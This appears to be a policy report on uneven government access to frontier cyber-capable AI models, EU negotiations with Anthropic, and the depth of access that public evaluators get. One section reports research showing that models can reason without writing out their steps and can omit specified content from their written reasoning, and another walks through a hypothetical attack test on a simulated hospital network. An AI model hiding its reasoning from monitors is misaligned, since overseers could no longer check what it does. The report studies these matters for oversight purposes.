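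Repair goes much faster when an organisation scans its own code, and this is the kind of repair that exclusion hinders most. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The product ran on Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers. That explanation is plausible, though Anthropic sells the product and doesn't say how serious the flaws were.

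Meanwhile, the operator has to keep up with the fixes that software vendors release. Microsoft's monthly security release in September contained about 974 fixes, according to a count cited by the security company Brinqa (2026). Brinqa calls it the largest such release by any vendor. Microsoft rated 58 of the flaws as more likely to be exploited, so a small team can start with those. The Commission considers applying fixes a greater challenge than disclosing flaws or releasing patches.

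### How long late access leaves an operator exposed

The harm from late access depends on when attackers get a similar tool. A simple calculation can show how the dates interact:

exposure = (defender's start date + repair time) − date on which attackers obtain similar capability

If the result is negative, the defender finished in time and the exposure is zero.

Suppose repair takes 90 days and attackers obtained the capability on 27 July 2026, when Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3. A defender who started on 7 April, the day Glasswing began, would finish on 6 July, three weeks before attackers had the capability. A defender who started on 10 September, when the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, would finish on 9 December and be exposed for 135 days.

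This is an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's risk. Kimi K3 was weaker than Mythos, especially at turning flaws into working attacks, so 27 July is probably too early a date for attacks on networks. A better date is the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, about five months after Mythos 5 came out, which the table dates to 9 November. The table also varies the repair time, from the two weeks maintainers take on average to fix a serious bug to a year for equipment that an operator can rarely stop.

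| Defender's start | Repair time | Exposure if attackers' date is 27 July | Exposure if attackers' date is 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April (first Glasswing partners) | 14 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| | 90 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| | 365 days | 254 days | 149 days |
| 2 June (Glasswing expansion) | 14 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| | 90 days | 35 days | 0 days |
| | 365 days | 310 days | 205 days |
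| 10 September (ENISA's access confirmed) | 14 days | 59 days | 0 days |
| | 90 days | 135 days | 30 days |
| | 365 days | 410 days | 305 days |
| 6 October (wider applications open) | 14 days | 85 days | 0 days |
| | 90 days | 161 days | 56 days |
| | 365 days | 436 days | 331 days |

Exposure depends heavily on the attackers' date. If repair takes 90 days, moving that date to November cuts the September defender's exposure from 135 days to 30. With the November date, even a defender who starts in October would have no exposure if they can repair everything in two weeks.

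Slow repair can outweigh the benefit of early access. An operator that needs a year for repairs is exposed for months even if it started in April. Starting in September with the same equipment would leave it exposed for 156 days longer, the full length of the delay. But a power company with old control systems would gain more from halving its repair time than from having joined Glasswing on the first day.

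The calculation assumes that the defender did nothing before getting Mythos. But an excluded operator could have used GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older models to find many of the easier flaws, and the Commission advises operators to start with models already available, including open ones. For shared software, the relevant start date is that of whoever repairs it, so the long exposures in the table apply mainly to the operator's own code and settings.

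The assumption that attackers will start when open weights are released is also uncertain. Some won't wait, because they can use stolen accounts or illegal resellers to reach closed models. Others will need weeks to learn to use a new model well. And a defender who finishes in time is safe only from the flaws that this generation of models can find, so the calculation would have to be redone for a more capable open-weight model.

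### What financial supervisors could and could not judge

Financial supervisors decide how quickly banks must repair weaknesses, which security tests they must pass and when a threat calls for emergency measures. To make these decisions well, supervisors need to know how serious the threat is. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the International Monetary Fund's finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017, and its warning that attacks on financial institutions could threaten the stability of the wider financial system.

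Authorities reacted quickly to Mythos Preview. Hours after the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in financial executives to warn them. Several large American banks began testing the model at the two officials' urging. The Bank of Canada summoned major lenders to a similar meeting the next day. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and officials on 23 April. A day later, Japan's Financial Services Agency hosted a meeting of public and private bodies, which agreed to set up a working group. Australia's bank supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, held several meetings with the country's banks.

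The American authorities could ask banks to try the model and report what they found. A supervisor whose banks had no access could pass on a warning and ask about patching, but it had to rely largely on Anthropic's account and other governments' tests to judge the size of the threat. That is risky. For example, a supervisor who saw only the misleading 72.4 per cent success rate on Firefox could have concluded that browsers were nearly defenceless.

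If a supervisor underestimates the threat, banks may keep patching on their usual schedule while attackers speed up. If it overestimates the threat, it may push banks to rush updates into payment systems, where a faulty update can stop customers from paying. Without a comparable model, the supervisor also has difficulty checking a bank's claim that it has repaired its most dangerous flaws. It can't have someone test the claim with such a model, so it relies mostly on the bank's word and the results of older tools.

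Public test results, such as the British AI Security Institute's April evaluation of Mythos Preview, filled part of this gap. But a supervisor would still have had to guess how the model would do against a large bank with a security team and decades of old software.

The president of the European Central Bank (ECB), Christine Lagarde, praised Anthropic for limiting access, even though European banks were among those left out. This is a reasonable position for a supervisor, because a restricted model is less likely to reach criminals. But the restriction also made it harder for the banks the ECB supervises to find out what the model would do to their systems.

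### Why the cost falls unevenly

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar at Cornell University, argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace can only be judged for a particular attacker and defender, by comparing what each stands to gain with what each has to spend. The costs depend mainly on whether an organisation has the skills to create and manage complex technology. Slayton disputes the view, often repeated, that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in while the defender has to guard everything.

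Slayton argues that attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers have simpler goals. But an attack that must cause precise physical damage can be very expensive. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply this argument to AI. If the models cut attackers' costs faster than defenders', attackers gain an advantage. Defenders with privileged access can counter this advantage if they manage to automate patching, detection and response.

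On this argument, access is most useful to an organisation that can act on the results. A national grid operator with its own security engineers loses a lot when a developer turns it away. A small water utility with one technician loses less from being refused, because it could not have worked through hundreds of findings anyway. The utility depends more on access for the firms that make and maintain its systems.

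In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Murphy and Stone call such organisations "trailing-edge". These organisations run old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. For some of them, spending little on security used to be a reasonable risk, because skilled attackers were scarce and had more lucrative targets than, for example, a small clinic. Murphy and Stone expect this to change as AI makes each additional attack cheaper. They also expect attackers to build exploits sooner, so even an organisation that learns to patch as fast as today's best defenders may still be too slow.

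Public bodies can also be trailing-edge organisations. In 2022, before any of these models existed, Costa Rica declared a national emergency because of a ransomware campaign against its government. Woodward and Rogoyski extend the idea to whole countries, arguing that a state is "in effect, on the trailing edge" if its adversaries have frontier models and its defenders do not.

The extension is only partly convincing. A wealthy country that loses access still has engineers, older models and the ability to install patches, so regaining access would restore its position fairly quickly. A trailing-edge hospital lacks most of these and would need someone to do the repairs even if it had access to the best model.

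One objection to focusing on frontier models is that basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this, and the figures for the first half of 2026 are consistent with it. In August, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that far more vulnerabilities were being published than before, but the number that attackers exploited was not growing from year to year.

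The objection is right about priorities. A hospital with unpatched servers should patch them before it tries to get Mythos, and it can do most of that work without a frontier model. In most places, governments would also do more good by spending their limited infrastructure security money on staff and updates.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to think that exclusion does no harm. The count of exploited flaws includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and Garrity's figures end before September, when the British cyber agency began to see a marked rise in attacks that used AI. Basic security is also becoming harder. An operator that could handle a hundred fixes a month may fall behind when there are nine hundred, even if it is just as careful as before. Good basic security also protects best against known weaknesses. An operator that has installed its updates and closed its open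 services still faces flaws that nobody has found yet, and to deal with those it needs a model at least as good as the attackers'.

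## What excluded public bodies asked for and what they obtained

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, first gained access to a Mythos model about five months after Anthropic announced the first one. Anthropic offered it access at the end of May 2026, withdrew the offer in June because of the US export order, and had given it access to Mythos 5 by 10 September. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, which ENISA could not use. OpenAI had meanwhile offered its own cyber model to a much wider range of European bodies. Being American did not guarantee early access to Mythos. The British testing institute got it in April, while one of the US government's main cyber agencies had to wait.

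### The Commission's talks with Anthropic

The European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic, starting shortly after the announcement of 7 April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. The talks stalled, and in late May Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case.

Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank (ECB) and several member states also demanded access, because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments rely on, and no European institution could see the findings. The ECB did so even though its president had praised Anthropic for restricting the model.

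The ministers' complaint was partly about information. A bank that knew which of its programs had an unrepaired flaw could have isolated those programs without using Mythos. But Anthropic reports flaws privately to the people who maintain the software, and sharing the findings with 27 governments would have made a leak more likely.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They warned that the EU's rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

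Some members wanted more than access to an American product. In a debate covered by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei called for "equivalent firepower". The Czech member Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová wanted Europe to spend its money on security testing, practical exercises and protecting infrastructure.

It is uncertain whether any of this changed Anthropic's mind. The Next Web wrote in June that the pressure had worked, but the Commission has never said so. Anthropic was already preparing its June expansion of Glasswing at the time and might have included ENISA anyway.

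### The offer and its withdrawal

Over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described this as about to happen, but the technology site Techzine wrote that Anthropic "is granting" access. CPO Magazine wrote that Anthropic had confirmed on 2 June that ENISA was one of the 150 new members, although the company's announcement that day named none of them.

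ENISA itself was more cautious. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," its spokesperson said. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quotes an ENISA source as saying that future access had "not yet been confirmed", and reports another source as saying that Anthropic and ENISA still had to agree on how to make it secure.

Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. The question arises with any closed model, because ENISA has to send it code or technical details of the network being tested. The Next Web suggested that the two sides also disagreed about sharing findings with member states and about which systems ENISA could test, but this was a guess, as neither side had disclosed the points in dispute.

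The US order of 12 June came before they had settled the terms. ENISA learned within days that access was no longer possible. Some existing Glasswing members, including the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access to Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Techzine inferred that Anthropic was deciding on access separately for each organisation.

A simpler possible explanation is that the order covered the model ENISA was waiting for. *EU cybersecurity agency set to get access to Anthropic's AI model* (Brandstätter, 2026) described the offer as one for the "forthcoming" Mythos model, and Nieuws.nl later reported that Anthropic had promised Mythos 5. This doesn't explain why Anthropic could not give the agency the preview in the meantime. The company may have been wary of adding a foreign public body days after its own government had told it to cut foreigners off.

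ENISA and Anthropic had arranged a meeting for 18 June before the order arrived, and the Commission confirmed that it would go ahead. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, the talks had moved towards finding a form of access that Anthropic could offer without breaching the order.

| Date (2026) | Event | What ENISA had |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | The Commission negotiates with Anthropic | No access |
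| 30–31 May | Anthropic says that ENISA can join Glasswing | An offer, with terms still open |
| Mid-June | Anthropic tells ENISA that access is no longer possible | No access |
| 30 June | The US government lifts its order | Continuing talks |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | Use of Mythos 5, but not of version 5.1 |

The table omits the date of the final agreement because it isn't public. The Next Web dates an agreement "in principle" to June, which seems to mean the offer. The two sides must have settled the terms between June and 10 September.

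Reports also give different lengths for the delay because they count from different dates. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three months from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners, while The Next Web counts five from the first announcement in April. The five-month figure better measures what ENISA missed, because the first Glasswing partners started work in April.

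The export order accounts directly for only a small part of the wait. The Commission's confirmation came 102 days after the offer. The order was in force for 18 of those days, and another 72 passed after it ended. Anthropic's continuing talks with the US government about foreign partners probably added to the delay. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the nature and scope of ENISA's access were also in dispute for months. Public evidence does not show which of these two issues took longer to resolve.

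### What ENISA has now

ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards are active in ENISA's version. If that version refuses some attack techniques, it may still be good for repairing software, but ENISA's tests would understate what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed.

The agency has since gained access to more models. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October it had advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and was also testing "a couple" of Chinese ones, as its director, Juhan Lepassaar, told Politico. The report does not list the versions, so it is unclear whether ENISA has moved on to Mythos 5.1 or could expect to receive the later 5.2.

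The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, did not need to negotiate access to the Chinese models. It is studying them alongside American and European systems. It runs them on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access or licences. The Commission does not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work.

ENISA does not appear to have published results from any of these tests. The work may still have been productive, since an agency should not publish unrepaired flaws it finds. But general measurements of a model's ability are less sensitive. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its measurements of Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced the model.

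ENISA wrote its main publication on the subject before it had access to Mythos. The July note on frontier AI (ENISA, 2026) advises national authorities and service providers on faster patching, incident response and network design. Staff began drafting it on 4 May and made the last edits on 19 June, a week after the US order. They relied on other agencies, security companies and conversations with industry for evidence on the newest models.

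One company told ENISA that it had registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, it registered about 500 a day. ENISA did not name the company or the tools, and without a comparable model it could do little to check whether other software makers should expect a similar increase.

The note also records that ENISA's own contacts asked for small and medium-sized companies to get guidance and access to the latest models, and for European organisations to be able to use such models and develop their own. Giving Mythos 5 to one agency in September met very little of that. For instance, it did not let a hospital or a small software company scan its own code with it.

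The note predicted that open-weight models might need 9 to 12 months to catch up, but Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up sooner at attacking simulated networks. Access to Mythos might not have improved the prediction much, because Anthropic's own forecast was similar.

ENISA got Mythos by negotiation, for defensive work. The Next Web presents this as an early example of the AI Act in practice, but the link is doubtful. The Act gives its enforcement powers to the Commission, which had been able to use them for only five weeks when it confirmed ENISA's access. The prospect of a formal demand may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, but no public evidence shows that it did.

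### OpenAI's offer to the EU

On 7 May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, as a limited preview for vetted teams (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Four days later, while the Commission was still waiting for Anthropic, OpenAI said it planned to give the Commission's AI Office access to both that model and the ordinary GPT-5.5 (Newman and Figueiredo, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, 2026).

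The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026) reports that the Commission welcomed the offer. According to LaCasse, a writer for the privacy association IAPP, Osborne also wrote that OpenAI had begun to contact member states directly.

| | OpenAI's offer | Anthropic's offer |
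|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 May | 30–31 May |
| Time since the model's limited release | Four days | Nearly eight weeks after Mythos Preview |
| Who could get access | Companies, governments, cyber authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office | ENISA |
| Main condition | OpenAI vets each security team | Defensive use only, other terms to be negotiated |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's offers differed most in their reach across the EU. Dozens of companies had already used GPT-5.5, including the telecommunications groups Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica and the Spanish bank BBVA, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. Anthropic offered one agency a place in a closed programme, so a European bank or grid operator would have needed a separate invitation.

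The access OpenAI gave the Commission is also useful to it as a regulator. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it would let the Commission "follow deployment of the model very closely, and address security concerns". He said the talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage" (Quartz, 2026).

OpenAI had good commercial reasons to be generous. Its main rival was refusing a market of some 450 million people, and European security teams that built their work around GPT-5.5 might not switch later. Osborne argued that AI developers alone should not decide what is safe, but OpenAI kept the final decision on which teams passed its vetting.

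TechRepublic went too far when it concluded from AISI's tests that European institutions could now protect themselves as well with GPT-5.5 as with Mythos. GPT-5.5 was a strong model too, but the tests measured how well a model attacks a simulated network, which doesn't show how many flaws it would help a particular bank find and repair.

In September, OpenAI again gave ENISA access sooner than Anthropic did. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. According to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), the agency received it before Mythos 5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which never put Mythos 5 on general sale and had to decide on access for each user separately.

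### Other governments and alliances

The United Kingdom did best among foreign governments. AISI had Mythos Preview in April, and some British financial institutions had access by the end of May. But AISI wanted to evaluate the model, whereas ENISA wanted to use it for defence. Anthropic could meet the British request by giving one team of testers access, and it got an independent assessment in return.

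NATO also joined Glasswing. Techzine names it among the roughly 200 organisations in the enlarged programme, but does not say when NATO started or what it uses Mythos for. NATO's participation does not guarantee that national cyber agencies in its 32 member states can use the model.

Outcomes for most other governments are hard to establish. Banks and authorities in Canada, Australia, India and Japan held meetings about Mythos in the spring, but that isn't evidence that anyone there obtained the model. Anthropic's June announcement doesn't make clear whether organisations in these countries, or in South Korea, were among the new members.

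Anthropic refused a member of a Chinese think tank who asked for access. The refusal is unsurprising, since Anthropic had attributed the espionage campaign of September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But a single request from a think tank is a poor test of how the company would treat a neutral country's health ministry or cyber agency.

### Uneven access inside the US government

American public bodies did not all get Mythos at the same time either. CISA, the civilian infrastructure agency, still did not have it in April. That spring, the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, was using the model and that the Treasury was seeking it.

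The NSA's access is surprising because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, which was in open dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, while CISA had no such dispute. A good relationship with the developer therefore cannot fully explain who got access. The NSA may have been an obvious early user because it has long experience of finding and exploiting software flaws, but the reports do not establish why it got access first.

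The order of access affected what the government could protect. Constantin reported that by June, Mythos had found flaws in classified systems. Those tests helped secure the government's most secret networks but did little for a water company, which would normally turn to CISA for advice. The report on CISA covers only the first weeks of the programme, so it is evidence of a late start but does not show whether the agency later got the model.

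### What seems to have decided the outcomes

Anthropic has not published its reasons for any of these decisions, and only about half a dozen cases are well documented, so any explanation is an inference. Several possible causes also coincide. Britain, for example, is a close US ally and has an experienced testing institute, so its case cannot show which mattered more.

Alliance with the United States seems necessary for access but not sufficient. Anthropic gave access to British bodies and NATO and refused the Chinese request. But ENISA had to wait until September, even though 23 of the EU's 27 members belong to NATO. Alliance may matter mainly because Anthropic consults the US government about foreign partners. If so, American officials are considering it as well as the company.

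There is little sign that market size helped, since the EU is a far larger market than Britain but got Mythos months later. The EU's size may still explain why OpenAI was so eager to make an offer, and it gave the Commission more bargaining power than a small country would have had. A government with neither a large market nor a regulator that AI companies fear might have waited longer than ENISA did, but none of these cases tests that.

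There is better evidence that testing expertise mattered. AISI had been measuring AI models' cyber ability since 2023 and could give Anthropic useful results within days or weeks. The European Commission acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 40 people in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. But they work for the regulator, and Anthropic made its offer to ENISA. NATO's admission is also evidence that expertise was not required, because the alliance is not known for testing AI models.

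Timing mattered in June. At least some organisations that were already using Mythos Preview could continue, while ENISA was still negotiating and got no access. If ENISA had agreed terms a fortnight earlier, it might have kept the preview through the 18 days of the order. However, Dragos, the best-documented example of a member that kept it, is an American company, so a European body might still have lost access.

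None of these advantages secured access to the next version. AISI, like ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 in September, according to an unnamed insider cited by Techzine. If that is right, the foreign public body with the closest working relationship with Anthropic had to ask for access again when the model changed.

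## Testing by public bodies: what evaluation access gives and where it stops

Public bodies in Britain and the United States test many of the strongest models before release, but only because developers agree to it. In September Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test it first. It then gave the institute the next version, Mythos 5.2, before launch. Since August the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access, but only to models covered by the AI Act. A government can learn from a test how dangerous a model is, but the tester has to run the model in an environment it can't escape.

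### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on what its developer lets the tester do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A black-box tester can only send requests to the model and read its responses. A grey-box tester can also see some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and can train the model further. A white-box tester can see and change everything inside the model.

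Black-box access varies in two ways that matter a great deal to public bodies: whether the safeguards are off, and whether the tester can read the reasoning the model writes down as it works. The table lists these separately and adds the developer's internal records.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | What a customer can get the model to do | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
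| Use with safeguards off | Roughly how capable the model is, and how much the safeguards hold back | Whether better tools or instructions would bring out more |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a failure was a real limit, a refusal or an accident | Whether the model worked out things it did not write down |
| Some internal values, and further training | A firmer upper limit on the model's abilities | Hidden behaviour that only full inspection would reveal |
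| Full inspection, including the weights | Abilities that questioning alone misses | How the developer uses and protects the model |
| Internal records | Whether the developer's claims match its own evidence | Whether the developer has shown everything |

Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a simulated hospital network. With ordinary access, the model refuses, which shows only that the safeguards stopped this request. The developer switches off the filters and supplies a version that wasn't trained to refuse, and the model gets halfway. Its written reasoning shows that it found a route but misread an error message, so the tester gives it a better tool. After further training on examples of successful attacks, the model takes over the network. A tester with only ordinary access could have reported that the same model posed little risk.

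Access to a model's internal values helps testers assess rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it. But if testers can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they can calculate how likely a particular answer is.

Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that a skilled outsider could use internal values to work out the model's size and structure, and might in extreme cases recover some of the weights. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers or by making testers work on its premises. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because anyone with enough hardware already has white-box access. But testers of open-weight models still have no right to see the developer's records of how it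 trained them.

Access to a developer's internal records can matter as much as access to the model. For instance, a developer might report only the results it got with safeguards switched on, which makes the model look safer than it would be after a successful jailbreak. Full internal reports would reveal the omission. OpenAI once gave the research organisation METR much less: only a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

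Time is often the tightest limit. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, outside evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most models. AISI and the testing firm Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they can't design new ones or repeat many that failed. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to build, so a public body has to prepare its hardest tests long before it sees the model. If the testing period is longer, though, the developer may change the model before release, and the results will then be for a slightly different version.

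The Code requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for significant jumps in ability, and white-box for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. This rule is sensible, but the developer usually knows first how large the jump is, so a public body would need some early evidence to argue for more than the minimum access.

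Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less useful. In research published on 2 December, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. A tester who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning can therefore conclude less from it than a year ago, which strengthens the case for letting testers look inside the models.

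### How the British and American testers obtain models

AISI tests leading models before and after release and passes its findings to the developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with AISI. British law does not require a developer to hand over a model.

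AISI publishes a good deal, including named results for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, but it doesn't always name the model. The December results include a model code-named DERWENT, which AISI described as the latest it had tested, without disclosing the developer. This suggests a workable compromise between secrecy and publication, in which other governments learn what the newest models can do but not which company to approach.

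CAISI, the American counterpart, works under agreements with individual companies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

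The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, announced the testing agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST did not say what CAISI may publish or what happens if a company declines to submit a model. A foreign government can't count on seeing the results, especially those from classified tests.

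The June 2026 executive order created a second voluntary route that gives the intelligence services a larger role. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", in consultation with other security officials. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

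The order allows up to 30 days for review, down from 90 in an earlier plan, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Thirty days is about the same as the 20 business days in the European Code. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before release, but this overlooks the agreements CAISI had announced four weeks earlier.

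### The missing test of Mythos 5.1

The Financial Times reported that AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release on 1 September, although comparable American organisations did. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's statement that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that this was the first time it had happened with an Anthropic model.

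Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the report. A spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and pointed out that it had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

British officials reportedly feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expected the trend to continue and argued that Britain could not base its AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded instead that governments should make independent safety testing compulsory.

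Another possible explanation, which has received less attention, is that AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests in August after an incident involving Mythos 5. It resumed most of its testing only around the end of September. Anthropic may have seen little point in sending a new cyber model to a tester that could not run its most demanding tests, or wanted to wait for better containment. No public evidence confirms this, and OpenAI did give AISI a model during the pause.

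TNW proposed telling an exception from a policy by checking whether AISI got the next model in time, and it did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-deployment testing, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. Anthropic released that model on 9 November.

The evidence suggests that Britain missed testing one version and then regained access. For about ten weeks, some organisations were using a Mythos model that AISI had not checked before its release. It is not publicly known whether the institute later received version 5.1, or whether it got as much time with 5.2 as the American testers did. The episode shows that a developer can skip a voluntary test without having to give a reason.

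### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission depends less on goodwill because the AI Act lets it require a developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access through its usual interface or by other technical means, which can include the source code, so the Commission can ask for more than black-box access.

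If the results are worrying, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 3 of the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. These powers therefore appear not to cover a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory or supplies only to customers in the United States.

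That is a serious gap for cyber defence, because an attacker can use a model against a European hospital even if the developer has never offered the model in Europe. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public safety, but the Act does not cover a developer that has placed nothing on the EU market.

Restricted models are a harder case. The definition does not require a sale to the general public, so supplying a model to a few European companies probably counts. A developer might reply that a closed programme for selected partners is not supply on a market. The Commission has a further argument for Mythos 5 because it has the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public in Europe. Mythos Preview had no public version. If the Commission's powers had been in force in April, when European banks most wanted to know what that model could do, its claim to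 use them would have been at its weakest.

By early December, no formal access demand, fine or recall under these powers appeared to be public. ENISA got Mythos 5 through negotiation. The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that the powers don't work, because they are four months old and a company may cooperate to avoid a formal request. But the heaviest sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, is of little use against a developer that excludes Europeans, because it would exclude them further.

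The AI Office also receives some information without having to request it. Signatories to the Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and must send the AI Office any available external reports along with their own. The Commission can learn from these tests without running them, provided the evaluators had enough access to produce useful findings.

### The EU's evaluation capacity and its testing platform

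The European Commission wants more of this expertise inside the EU. Its July action plan provides for two separate facilities that will test AI models for cybersecurity.

| | Evaluation capacity | Testing platform |
|---|---|---|
| Due | 2027 | End of 2026 |
| Main question | How dangerous is the model, and do the developer's safeguards reduce the risk? | How well does the model perform a particular security task? |
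| Organiser | To be found through a call for proposals | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre |
| Main users | Developers that need an outside evaluation, and the AI Office | Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure |

The evaluation capacity would give developers a European option for independent evaluation. It would also warn the Commission early about new risks in biotechnology and cybersecurity. It will not certify that a model complies with the law. The Commission plans to propose criteria for all outside evaluators under the Code, and these criteria might improve testing sooner than a new organisation could.

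A power company could use the platform to test a model on a simulated copy of its control systems before using it on the real ones. The organisers intend to adapt existing simulated networks and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can contribute their own test environments and may receive combined results in return. ENISA will control access to the platform and collect the results, but participants have to bring their own tools and model access and pay their own costs. A large grid operator can do that, but a small utility probably can't unless a national agency runs the tests for it.

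Progress is hard to judge from outside. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre were already testing models in October, which should help them manage a shared platform. The Commission does not appear to have announced the platform's opening or chosen anyone to run the evaluation capacity. If the capacity opens late in 2027, and models improve as fast as they did up to early 2026, its first staff will have to test models far stronger than those that prompted the plan.

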